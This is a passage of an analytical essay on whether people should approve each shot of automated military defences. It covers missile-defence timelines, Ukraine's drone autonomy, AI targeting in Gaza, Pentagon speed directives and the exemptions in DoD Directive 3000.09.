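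Deveraux, writing for the US Army War College, proposes organising that work as follows: operators would need certification, orders would specify who may activate the weapon, planners would restrict its area and targets, and units would investigate mistakes. In one of Deveraux's scenarios, a swarm of small drones protects ground troops by flying into enemy drones. An operator supervises the swarm from a tablet, but the commander may drop this supervision if the unit comes under attack or is about to be overrun. Friendly aircraft may well be on their way to help at that moment, so the restrictions on area and targets would have to allow for them.

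DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, also wants the Department of Defense to judge AI by how far people keep control of the whole process, rather than by where a person stands in the loop. Some manufacturers want to go further and reduce the human role over time. Barrett reports that the technology chief of Epirus, which makes counter-drone weapons, wants people to approve shots at first, and later only to start the loop and stay outside it. Epirus has a commercial interest in that outcome, but its argument about drones arriving in large numbers may still be right.

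The main objection is that a decision made hours earlier cannot take account of everything that later enters the area. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, points out that an autonomous weapon, once deployed, can use force for a period without direct human approval. The longer this period lasts, the more can change. If unexpected aircraft cross the defended area once every 50 hours on average, the chance of at least one crossing is about 0.3% in ten minutes, 2% in an hour and 38% in a day.

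Not every unexpected aircraft would meet the conditions for firing, but better conditions cannot remove the problem, because whoever writes them has to imagine each harmless case in advance. A time limit helps more directly. If the authorisation lapses after ten minutes, an officer has to look at the current air picture before renewing it. However, if the officer is busy or forgets, there will be a gap in the defence.

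Writing in JURIST, the law lecturer Elliot Winter reports similar limits from the chair of the UN's expert talks on autonomous weapons. They include a defined area of operation, mission settings that the system cannot significantly change and a way to deactivate it in time. Winter would add human supervision throughout, with the ability to intervene. Winter argues largely from racial and gender bias in software that identifies people, which is hardly a concern when the target is a missile. Supervision also gives little control over an individual shot when the operator has six seconds. It is more useful between attacks, when someone can notice an airliner approaching and set the weapon to require human approval before firing.

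### Earlier detection and more layers

A commander who wants to keep human approval can try to give the officer more time to decide. The most direct way is to detect the attacker farther away, but the time this gains depends on the attacker's speed.

| Attacker | Speed | Time gained by detecting it 10 km earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Hypersonic missile | 2,000 m/s | 5 seconds |
| Supersonic missile | 850 m/s | 12 seconds |
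| Subsonic missile | 300 m/s | 33 seconds |
| Propeller drone (Geran-2) | 51 m/s | 3 minutes 15 seconds |

For the supersonic missile in the earlier example, another 10 km of warning would raise the officer's time from 18 to 30 seconds. Patriot batteries can now get such warning from distant radars through a command network called IBCS. Defense-Aerospace's *Patriot Modernization Ties New Interceptor Program to CAML Launchers for Rear-Arc Engagements* describes a test in which soldiers used IBCS to track and engage manoeuvring targets that imitated cruise missiles. The equipment is expensive; the Congressional Research Service puts the price of a Patriot battalion with IBCS and new radars at about $1.8 billion. A network also adds ways for the defence to fail, because an enemy can jam it and a target's old position can look current.

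Several layers of defence make a slow decision less deadly. Suppose an outer layer of interceptors stops 80% of missiles if it fires automatically but only 70% if an officer has to approve each shot. Requiring approval then lets through 10 more missiles in every 100. If a gun near the ship stops half of the missiles that get past the interceptors, 10% get through under automatic fire and 15% under approval, a difference of 5 in every 100.

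The gun can fire automatically with less danger to friendly aircraft because it covers a small area. A circle with a radius of 3.6 km has about one-seventieth the area of one with a radius of 30 km, so pilots can more easily stay out of it. But the gun is the last layer of defence, so it has only a few seconds to fire, and wreckage from a missile destroyed so close may still hit the ship.

Fighters can form another layer of defence far ahead of the ships. In Warrior Maven's *Red Sea Navy Commander Details Air-to-Air Kills of Houthi Drone Attacks*, a US Navy commander explains that a ship can send a track to a fighter, whose radar then examines it more closely. This gives the ship an earlier shot and a better identification. But it also puts more friendly aircraft in the air, and their crews have to return past the same ships, as the Super Hornets near Gettysburg did.

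### Better identification

A correct reply from a friendly transponder clears a track in under a second, which leaves the officer more time for other tracks. In 2017, DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, listed better identification and a newer coded transponder system among the purposes of a Patriot upgrade. But SIPRI notes that such equipment can positively identify only friends, so an officer still has to investigate every track that doesn't reply.

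Officers interviewed in *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) described how much work operators still have to do to identify targets. A missile from Yemen was easy to recognise, but drones flew like aircraft. When a drone passed near a friendly jet, the radar or the crew could swap their tracks, so operators selected each doubtful object, checked it and queried it again. A former destroyer captain called this hard with two aircraft and "very, very hard" with 15 plus missiles and drones.

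Removing false tracks also saves time. The same captain described streaks of clutter that seemed to approach at 780 knots, about 400 metres per second, and then vanished. A crew that routinely deletes such tracks may eventually delete a real missile's track by mistake. Sharing identities over the Link 16 network can save each ship from repeating the checks, but one ship can impose a label even if another disagrees, and every crew on the network may then see the wrong label.

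### Authority on watch

Letting the person on watch fire without asking a superior requires almost no new equipment. In the earlier example of an operator who reports to a superior, it would save 12 of the 24 seconds, as much time as detecting a supersonic missile 10 km farther away would gain.

Hawley writes that after the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, the US Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and that asking its controllers for permission would often have taken too long against a ballistic missile. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody died because of the change. It protected pilots, because the controllers had a wider view of the airspace than an isolated battery.

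An operator who decides alone loses that wider view. A commander can compromise by letting the watch engage low, fast and close tracks on its own and requiring a call for the rest. Deveraux advises against keeping the authority to use autonomous weapons at unnecessarily high levels. The people on watch also have to know that they have the authority to engage, and the night crew at Tower 22 did not know they had it.

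### Jamming, alarms and shelters

A crew can take some protective steps, such as using jamming and decoys to draw a missile away, before deciding whether to shoot. SIPRI notes that some vehicle systems also use these measures, including infrared jammers that disrupt a missile's guidance. If the track turns out to be an airliner, the crew can stop jamming, but they may not be able to recall an interceptor. However, jamming can disturb friendly radios and civilian navigation, and it may have no effect on a drone that needs no outside signal.

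Sounding an alarm requires much weaker evidence than firing. Suppose a track has a 1% chance of being an attacker, and an attack would kill 30 people in the open but only five in shelters. Sounding the alarm for 100 such tracks would, on average, save 25 lives and cause 99 needless interruptions. In the first example of the earlier calculation, automatic fire was justified only if the track was at least 63% likely to be hostile. A base could therefore let software sound the alarm but still require a person to approve the shot.

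False alarms make soldiers lose sleep and working time, and after the tenth in a week they may walk to the shelter instead of running. Strong roofs and walls around sleeping quarters avoid this problem because they protect people who have had no warning. But they take money and labour to build, and they don't protect anyone working outside. An alarm doesn't help if the sensors miss the drone, as they did at Port Shuaiba.

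### Attacks that leave no time for approval

None of these measures leaves time to approve a shot at an anti-tank rocket fired from 100 metres away. A sensor can detect the rocket in flight only after launch, so jamming would also have to start automatically. A mortar bomb that climbs to 250 metres leaves about four seconds, which might be enough for people to drop to the ground after an alarm.

A sea-skimming hypersonic missile leaves the officer less than a second to decide if the ship relies on its own radar. If a radar aircraft at 3,000 metres detected the missile 235 km away and immediately sent the track to the ship, the officer would have about 100 seconds. Human approval is therefore possible in principle, but only while the aircraft is in position and its link to the ship works.

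Extra time helps less against saturation. In the earlier case of 20 tracks in 60 seconds, 12 more seconds would let the operator review one more track, but reviewing all 20 would take 200 seconds. The commander then has to add operators, approve tracks in groups, or let the weapon fire under preset conditions at the tracks nobody can review in time.

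## How time pressure spreads beyond missile defence

The case for automatic fire is strongest when a missile will hit a ship within seconds. The missile is already in flight, its speed sets the deadline, nobody is aboard it, and a delay may kill the ship's crew. Planners and commentators now cite time pressure when discussing drones that take minutes to arrive, attacks on soldiers and vehicles, lists of bombing targets, and equipment purchases. Most of these cases lack at least one of the features that make the case for automatic missile defence strong.

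### Move and countermove

The spread usually begins when an attacker sends faster weapons, or more of them. The defender cannot approve every shot in time, so it lets some weapons fire under preset conditions. The attacker responds with jamming, decoys or still faster weapons, and the defender automates more. Each side can then cite the other's pace as a reason not to slow down.

Part of the air war over Ukraine has followed this pattern. RBC-Ukraine's *Drones on the battlefield should be controlled from any city* (2025) is an interview with Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister and now its defence minister. The interviewer said that Russia launched Shahed drones, Ukraine jammed them, Russia fitted them with 12 to 16 antennas to get past the jamming, and once Ukraine had countered those, Russia launched jet-powered drones. Fedorov agreed, and added that if Ukraine stopped for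 even a day or a week, it would "risk falling behind Russia for good". Only the jet-powered drones gave Ukrainian crews less time to decide, and Fedorov was warning about a pause in research, not about an officer pausing before firing.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that a force works at human speed as long as a person makes the decisions, while an adversary that removed the person would work at machine speed. The author applies this only to certain kinds of decision and draws mainly on evidence from cyberattacks. The average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first known use in an attack fell from a year in about 2021 to a day in 2026. The time available in missile defence has not fallen as sharply, because weapons still have to fly to their targets.

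If an enemy no longer needs an operator for each weapon, it may be able to launch more of them at once, which makes saturation more likely. Removing human approval does not by itself shorten the defender's engagement window, because a missile takes just as long to arrive however long its launch took to approve.

How quickly the enemy decides matters more in a duel, when two crews find each other at the same moment. UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026) reports that Ukraine's drone branch hit its targets at an average distance of 3.55 km in autumn 2026. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers that distance in about 128 seconds. If one crew spends ten seconds on approval before launch, its drone arrives ten seconds after the enemy's, which could get the crew killed. A drone less than 10% faster would make up for the delay, but often approval causes no delay, because the pilot looks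 for the target while the drone is flying.

### Time that is short by nature or by choice

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes inherent from induced scarcity of time. The scarcity is inherent when a missile is on its way, and induced when commanders press people to keep up with a machine. Both of the paper's examples involve decision-support systems, which recommend an action but leave the decision to a person.

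Amoroso and colleagues use nuclear early warning as an example of a task where time is inherently scarce, because a missile usually takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. Supporters of using AI for early warning expect software to recognise a launch sooner and with fewer errors, giving leaders longer to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that someone has to check the software's answer, because good test results do not show whether a particular alarm is real, the software can make mistakes that no person would make, and its reasoning is hard to inspect. If software cut the time needed to recognise a launch from eight minutes to three, but officers then needed six minutes to check the result, leaders would have one minute less than before.

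The officers cannot safely skip the check, because real nuclear attacks are rare. If a system gives one false alarm every ten years and the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 each year, only about 1% of alarms are real. That rate would be tolerable for an alarm that sends soldiers to shelters, but not for one that may start a nuclear war.

A ship's interceptor can stop the missile that threatens the crew, but a nuclear counterstrike does not stop missiles already in flight. Leaders have to decide before impact mainly if they fear losing their own missiles or command posts. A state with submarines that can strike back later has less reason to hurry. The deadline therefore depends on more than the missile's flight time, and governments can extend it by changing their forces and plans.

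Amoroso and colleagues' example of induced scarcity is Israel's reported use of AI to find bombing targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. They rely on investigations by the magazines +972 and Local Call, which quoted anonymous members of the army's targeting division. According to one source, the division had gone from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. People still had to approve each target, but a source said their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. Another source said they spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The army has said that its systems only assist analysts, who must examine each target independently.

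If the sources are right, the approval step could prevent few mistakes. Lavender reportedly marked the wrong person in about 10% of cases, and checking a target's sex cannot show whether a man is a civilian. Amoroso and colleagues add that reviewers had a personal reason to agree with the software, because they could blame the machine if they accepted a bad recommendation but would take the blame themselves if they wrongly rejected a good one.

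The army could have given reviewers more time. Checking 100 targets a day for 20 minutes each takes about 33 hours of work, which five people could do in shifts of less than seven hours. At 20 seconds each, one person can check all 100 in about 33 minutes. Commanders who cannot find five qualified reviewers can approve fewer targets.

If a reviewer takes ten more minutes while a missile is approaching a ship, sailors may die, but a building on a target list will usually still be there after the same delay. Some targets, such as a rocket crew about to launch, do leave little time, but this does not justify a 20-second check for everything else on the list. Amoroso and colleagues recommend designing systems that deliberately slow down high-stakes decisions, which is possible only when people control the deadline.

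Ukraine's Avengers software raises the same problem on a larger scale. It can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in drone and camera footage, or about one every 50 seconds, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. People still validate the targets and decide which ones are worth scarce ammunition. If each check took five minutes, 25 people working 40 hours a week could check them all. According to the article, tired analysts may accept recommendations without a real check. That would be a problem of staffing and priorities more than of reaction time.

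### Ukraine's drone operators

Much of Ukraine's interest in autonomy comes from the danger to the people who fly its drones. Russia created Rubicon, an elite drone unit, in 2024. It has about 5,000 members and hunts Ukrainian operators up to ten kilometres behind the front, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Situace se otočila. Rusové nasadili obávanou speciální jednotku a likvidují operátory*, a Czech summary of a Financial Times analysis. A Ukrainian operator says in the article that a drone is easy to replace but a pilot is not. Crews try to stay alive by disguising their antennas, changing launch sites and moving as little as possible. In El HuffPost's *Un experto en drones de Ucrania, sobre la nueva fase*, an official of Ukraine's territorial defence forces calls drone operators the main target of Russian units.

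One brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week, according to The Cipher Brief, and Russian pressure in Kursk became so heavy that Ukrainian forces withdrew. Wounded soldiers wait 24 to 72 hours for evacuation, so they may now lose a limb to injuries that doctors could once have treated easily.

Such a week seems unusual, judging by more recent figures. In December 2026 Robert Brovdi, commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, disclosed the branch's deaths for the first time. UNIAN reports 82 dead between September and November, when the branch carried out 710,564 missions, or about one death for every 8,700 missions. The count excludes the wounded, as well as drone crews in other parts of the armed forces, and Brovdi has an interest in showing that his losses are low.

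Rubicon's own data do not show how much of its effort goes into killing operators. Forsal.pl's *Z-bloger wypunktował dronową elitę Putina* gives a pro-war Russian blogger's breakdown of the unit's published hits and warns that such numbers are probably inflated. Unmanned systems were 36.7% of the hits, and communications and reconnaissance equipment 16.7%. Only 6.6% were soldiers in the open, but another 15.8% were fortified positions, where operators often shelter. Rubicon may also be trying to cut operators off from their drones by destroying antennas and vehicles.

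Faster permission to fire would probably save few of these operators, because they die when an enemy drone finds their position, often after they have sent signals or moved. Ukraine has also responded by hunting Rubicon's operators since summer 2025. Forsal.pl's *Kryzys dronowej elity Putina* reports that the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, found that Russian drone forces became markedly less effective in early 2026. The institute also attributes Rubicon's decline to hasty expansion and poorer training.

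Ukraine wants to move its people out of reach as well. In the 2025 interview, Fedorov said operators had to get off the battlefield because of Rubicon. He wanted them to control drones from any city in the country first, and expected full autonomy to take years. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes the wider aim as replacing soldiers in direct combat with unmanned systems, partly because Ukraine has too few people. The Cipher Brief reports that frontline units have 50 to 60% of their intended strength, and some have as little as 30%. In late 2025, armed ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days. Operators controlled them from safe places, and crews reloaded them every 48 hours.

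In April 2026 Fedorov announced that pilots had shot down targets with interceptor drones they flew from hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. The Kyiv Independent reports that more than ten manufacturers had added remote control to their interceptors, so pilots could work from Kyiv, Lviv or abroad. A person still flies the interceptor, but someone else presumably has to prepare it near the launch site.

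Moving the pilot away can create a need for automation. If the video arrives 0.2 seconds late and the interceptor is closing on its target at 150 metres per second, the two drones are 30 metres closer than they appear on the pilot's screen, which could be enough to cause a miss. Software on the interceptor can correct its course in the last moments without deciding what to attack.

Jamming is another reason for putting software on the drone. In a common arrangement called "target lock", a person selects a target on the drone's camera and the software tracks it. If jamming cuts the link, the drone can finish the attack by itself. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former operator and now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, describes this in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which summarises a Business Insider report. A drone can also lose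 its signal without enemy interference. The Hornet strike drone, for example, communicates through a Starlink terminal, and a steep dive can turn the antenna away from the satellite.

Ukraine went further in Operation Spider's Web in June 2025, when trucks secretly carried drones close to Russian air bases. Ukraine reported that some drones lost their signal, then followed a planned route with the help of AI and armed their warheads automatically when they detected their targets. The targets were parked aircraft, so time was not short. People had chosen the bases and the kind of target long before the drones took off.

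UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* cites lost signals, distance from the operator and events that unfold in fractions of a second as reasons for using AI on drones and missiles. Only the last is directly about speed, so slow human approval explains little of Ukraine's move towards autonomy.

| Development | Main problem it addresses | Who selects the target |
|---|---|---|
| Octopus interceptors under preset rules | latency | software, within the rules |
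| Interceptors flown from distant cities | danger to operators near the front | remote pilot |
| Frontline ground robots | danger to infantry | remote operator |
| Target lock | lost signal | operator, before the signal is lost |
| Spider's Web drones that lost contact | lost signal | people chose the base and kind of target in advance |
| Avengers | too much footage for people to search | software proposes, people validate |

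Only the first row involves a weapon that has to fire before a person can approve the shot. A reliable link that an enemy could not jam would remove much of the need for target lock, but it would not help an officer who has to judge 50 approaching drones at once.

### Whether rivals already fire without approval

People who want to drop human approval sometimes argue that the enemy has already done so. The Cipher Brief article presents this mostly as a possibility, saying that adversaries "may not accept the same ceiling". Public evidence supports the claim in a few cases, but not as a general practice.

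The most direct evidence about Russia concerns a Molniya drone that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three people. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that an analysis of the debris showed the drone had selected its target by itself using AI. The report does not establish how much a person had decided beforehand, such as whether an operator had sent the drone to look for a certain kind of target or had left it free to attack anything it recognised. It also does not suggest that Russia had only seconds to act, since the petrol station was a fixed target.

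Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, told New Scientist that ten Ukrainian "Terminator" quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years ago with no link to an operator. Crews later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026) describes these statements as the only evidence that weapons of this kind have killed soldiers with no person involved after launch. A Russian planner could cite the attack as proof that the enemy fires without approval, just as a Ukrainian planner could cite Zaporizhzhia.

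Older assessments found no such weapons in regular use. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* concluded that drones with machine vision could not yet distinguish targets independently. CSIS found that true autonomy had not reached the battlefield. These findings no longer describe every drone. LB.ua reports that Ukrainian troops use the Bumblebee, a drone that can pick out a particular target and work with or without a pilot. But in August 2026, UNIAN quoted Zhluktenko as saying that all systems on the battlefield still had a human in the loop to a considerable extent.

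It is hard to prove that an enemy requires human approval before its weapons attack. A remotely piloted drone may look the same as an autonomous one, and a software update can change how it works overnight. Planners who assume the enemy does not require approval may remove it from their own weapons, which gives the enemy a real example to cite if it does the same.

### The Pentagon's push for speed

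The United States has made speed a goal of its military AI programme. On 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, in a memorandum to senior leaders. He wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Most of this speed concerns development and adoption. Hegseth wants the military to use new commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by statute, and the obstacles he wants to remove include some testing and certification. Swarm Forge, one of seven leading projects, brings elite units and technology companies together to try new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign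 planning to kill chain execution".

That last phrase brings the programme closer to firing decisions, but the public text does not say whether a person must approve each shot. The text requires the projects to measure how quickly they deploy systems and complete operational cycles, but includes no specific measure of mistaken fire. Leaders who receive monthly reports on speed may well press people to decide faster, even when the enemy's actions do not require it. Annett, writing for the US National Defense University, expects faster decisions to bring a decisive military advantage, but warns that the emphasis on speed gives less weight to shared international norms.

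The counter-drone memorandum of September 2026 addresses administrative delay. It requires officials who review requests for counter-drone equipment to treat delays as operational risks, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). The bottlenecks include radio frequencies and safety reviews. A spokesman for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone body, described the policy as "treating administrative delay as risk".

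According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should normally take no more than ten days, and officials are to grant temporary approvals when tests show a low or manageable risk. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which gives reviewers a reason to approve it. The corrected November version of the memo adds to that incentive by telling officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction", as Vincent reports.

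These changes speed up the approval of equipment but leave the rules for firing unchanged, according to the department's announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. The attacks on Tower 22 and Port Shuaiba support the case for getting equipment to bases faster better than the case for automatic fire, because both bases lacked suitable weapons.

Equipment brought in quickly can endanger the people it is there to protect if its safety review is rushed. An army explosive safety specialist warned in March 2026 that the Pentagon was in such a rush to deal with drones that people were ignoring basic safety principles, according to CBS News' *Pentagon rush to counter drone threat may be undermining safety standards*. The warning was in a memorandum about a small explosive device on a drone, which had gone off indoors and injured a soldier. An army colonel dismissed the specialist's comments as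 opinion. One accident cannot show that speed made such injuries more common.

Separate guidance from January 2026 did affect decisions to act. The Department of War's *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland* says the task force is empowering base commanders to act decisively against drones. The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland* quotes an official summary that says commanders may extend their defences beyond the fence.

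On 9 February border officers at Fort Bliss in Texas used a laser weapon borrowed from the Pentagon to shoot down metallic party balloons that they had mistaken for drug cartels' drones. The officers had not coordinated with the Federal Aviation Administration, which then temporarily closed the airspace around El Paso's airport. The mistake shows why people with quick access to a weapon also need good identification and contact with air traffic controllers. The new guidance was not directly to blame, since border officers rather than a base commander used the laser.

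Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would give the push for unmanned weapons a permanent headquarters. A memorandum of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating its commander and 1 October 2027 for its first operational capability, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memorandum, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component command.

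The command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable unmanned forces and win "the cost exchange" by making the enemy spend more than the United States does. The mission does not require weapons to fire without approval, but a force with thousands of drones and far fewer operators will have a strong practical reason to let one person control many drones, which would leave that person less time for each decision.

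### Where approval has survived

Time pressure does not always lead armed forces to give up human approval, even in missile defence, where the change should appear first. The US Army stopped using Patriot's automatic mode after it shot down friendly aircraft, and US Navy crews normally keep a human decision before Aegis fires. Mistaken attacks can therefore reverse a move towards automation, at least when the victims are on one's own side and commanders cannot ignore them.

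Ukraine has kept formal limits on autonomy under much greater pressure. Its defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages of an interception, according to UNITED24 Media. These rules are hard to reconcile with The Cipher Brief's report that Octopus needs no approval for each interception. Crews may use Octopus more cautiously than its design requires, or the rules may have exceptions. UNITED24 Media also reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for autonomous weapons that use AI, so the limits may be weaker than they sound.

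There are also practical reasons to keep a person involved. An expert interviewed by UNN says a drone sent 200 km on its own may develop a fault and threaten friendly troops or civilians. The expert expects operators to remain necessary in the short and medium term, if only to guide a weapon to the right area before it searches for a target.

Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, doubts that human involvement means much. In UNITED24 Media's article, he calls the idea of a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument", because operators almost always face pressure to defer to the speed and authority of AI. The reports from Gaza fit this description, since the software proposed a target and the reviewer had to find a reason to refuse. With target lock, the pilot chooses the target first, so there is no recommendation to defer to, but the pilot may be unable to call off the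 attack once the link is lost.

The fastest weapons in regular use mostly attack rockets, missiles and drones, not people. Commanders can allow these weapons to act automatically without giving the same permission to weapons that search for soldiers. If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the drones in the attack near Bakhmut were allowed to select and kill people automatically. They had no incoming weapon to stop, so the need to react within seconds, which justifies automatic missile defence, could not justify this permission.

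## Rules for weapons that defend against time-critical attacks

Since 2012, American policy has treated weapons that stop incoming attacks more leniently than other autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, in November 2012 and replaced it with the current version in January 2023. Both versions require three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. Supervised weapons for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt from this review.

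### The exemption in 2012 and 2023

The two versions differ in what the weapon may defend and what it may fire at.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | anything except people | materiel, meaning equipment |
| Bases with personnel | exempt | exempt, even if the weapon stands elsewhere and defends the base over a network |
| Crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft | exempt if the weapon is aboard | exempt if the weapon is aboard or on a network |
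| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels | not exempt | exempt, whether or not the attack is time-critical |
| Human supervision | required | required |

With networked defence, a launcher on one ship can protect another ship, and a battery some distance away can protect a base. The network may help operators identify aircraft, since it can give them the wider view of the airspace that the isolated Patriot battery lacked in 2003. It also makes "local" harder to define, because the weapon and its operator may both be far from the people they defend.

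The Department of Defense made a larger change in 2023 when it added a separate exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. A person must still be able to stop the weapon, and it may engage only materiel. But the conditions about local defence and time-critical or saturation attacks do not apply, so the weapon is exempt from the senior review even if its operator has ten minutes to decide.

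Protecting a crew cannot justify this for an uncrewed vessel. In the first example of the earlier calculation, automatic fire led to fewer deaths than requiring approval when a track was at least 63% likely to be hostile. If a successful attack would kill one person instead of 30, that threshold rises to 98%, and if it would kill nobody, automatic fire can only add deaths. Losing the vessel could endanger people elsewhere, for example if it carried the radar that warns a fleet. The calculation should include those deaths, but the exemption applies even when losing the vessel would endanger nobody.

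Supervising an uncrewed vessel also depends on a radio link. The 2012 text required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not start selecting new targets when communications failed. The 2023 text has no such sentence. A weapon designed to select its own targets after losing contact would count as autonomous and would normally need the senior review. If it defends an uncrewed vessel, however, its makers can argue that it is exempt as long as operators can stop it when the link works.

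### Weapons that may fire at people

Neither version bans autonomous weapons that select people as targets. The 2012 exemption excluded them and the 2023 exemption covers only materiel, so under both versions such a weapon has to go through the senior review, where officials may approve it.

In ordinary military usage, "materiel" includes crewed aircraft, vehicles and boats. A gun that defends an uncrewed vessel by sinking a crewed speedboat has therefore engaged materiel, even though the only people at risk were in the speedboat. The 2012 wording left more room for argument, since one could say that selecting a cockpit with a pilot in it means selecting a person.

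A stricter rule would limit the exemption to munitions and uncrewed aircraft. Defenders would lose little time, because crewed aircraft usually leave longer for a decision than the missiles they fire. The Vincennes crew had almost five minutes to assess an aircraft they mistook for a fighter. But no wording can prevent defenders or their systems from misidentifying a target. The Tornado that Patriot shot down in 2003 was a crewed jet, which the exemption would not have covered, but the software had classified it as a munition.

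### Judgement without approval of each shot

The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. Such a requirement would be hard to reconcile with the directive's process for officials to approve weapons that select their own targets.

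The directive does not specify what level of human judgement is appropriate. For a planned strike it might be a person's decision about each target, and for a ship under missile attack it might be the captain's earlier decision to switch on the automatic mode. The second reading is easier to support under the 2023 version. Before development, reviewing officials must check that the design allows for human judgement "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon", whereas the 2012 version mentioned only judgement in the use of force. A commander can therefore satisfy the directive by setting good conditions for the weapon's use the day before an attack.

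NDTV reports that a Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This may be accurate for AI, but it does not mean that a person approves every shot, because Phalanx was already selecting targets in its automatic mode decades before the current AI programmes began.

### What a weapon skips

The exemption saves no time during an attack, because the senior review takes place long before and does not affect how quickly the weapon fires. The need to respond within seconds is a strong argument for automatic fire against some missiles, but it does not justify skipping the review.

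A better argument for the exemption is administrative. Armed forces have used these defences for decades, the attacks are dangerous enough to make delays in fielding harmful, and the three very senior officials who would otherwise review the weapons have limited time. Exempt weapons must still go through realistic testing and a legal review, and their operators need training. The department must also document that each weapon qualifies for the exemption, once before development and again before fielding.

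However, an exempt weapon skips the senior review's check that its design and the plan for using it account for "risks to non-targets". Patriot shows why that check matters even for a familiar kind of defence, since its criteria for identifying missiles were broad enough to include a friendly Tornado. Senior officials who had to approve the risk to friendly aircraft might have asked why the criteria were so broad, although they could not have known that one battery in Kuwait would lack its identification codes.

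If the department substantially changes the algorithms of a weapon that has passed the senior review, the weapon has to go through the review again. The department can make such changes to an exempt weapon without the review, as long as the weapon's intended use still fits the exemption. For example, a gun whose software follows simple speed limits could receive a machine-learning system for recognising drones without the three officials reviewing it. The department would still have to test the change.

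Officials are also under pressure to complete the remaining checks faster. Besides setting a ten-day target for legal reviews, the counter-drone memorandum of September 2026 requires officials to reuse test results and safety measures that another service or agency has already cleared, ExecutiveGov reports. This is meant to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat. It avoids needless repetition, but two bases with the same threat may have very different friendly traffic. For example, a gun tested in an empty desert might next go to a base beside an airport.

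In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for weapons that would otherwise need it. The 2012 version still required the legal review in those cases. The 2023 waiver covers the whole section on senior review, including its legal review. But a separate passage still requires legal reviews of all such weapons, so the change probably matters less than it seems.

### The revision of 2026

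In early June 2026 President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). His national security presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report.

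The deadline passed in early September. As of early December, the department does not appear to have published a new directive, though it may have finished one without releasing it. It revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing the change. The 2023 exemption remains the latest one known to the public.

The doctrine gives some idea of the direction policy may take. It states that the speed of future warfare and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also states that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and that the armed forces need unambiguous ethical guidelines, which it does not supply. Neither passage settles what will happen to the exemption, because doctrine about choosing targets does not replace the directive on designing and fielding weapons.

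A revision could widen the exemption by removing the word "materiel", or make it irrelevant by ending the senior review for every weapon. The department could also keep the exemption and define its terms. The 2023 glossary defines "specific target group" but not "time-critical", "saturation" or "local defense". The Geran-2 drone in the earlier example left a person five and a half minutes, and the directive doesn't make clear whether that is time-critical. Just Security argued in July that the department should update its definitions without starting from scratch, and these three terms would be a sensible place to begin.

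### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts all others. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes its latest appeal. In *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026), the ICRC says governments are responsible for setting such rules.

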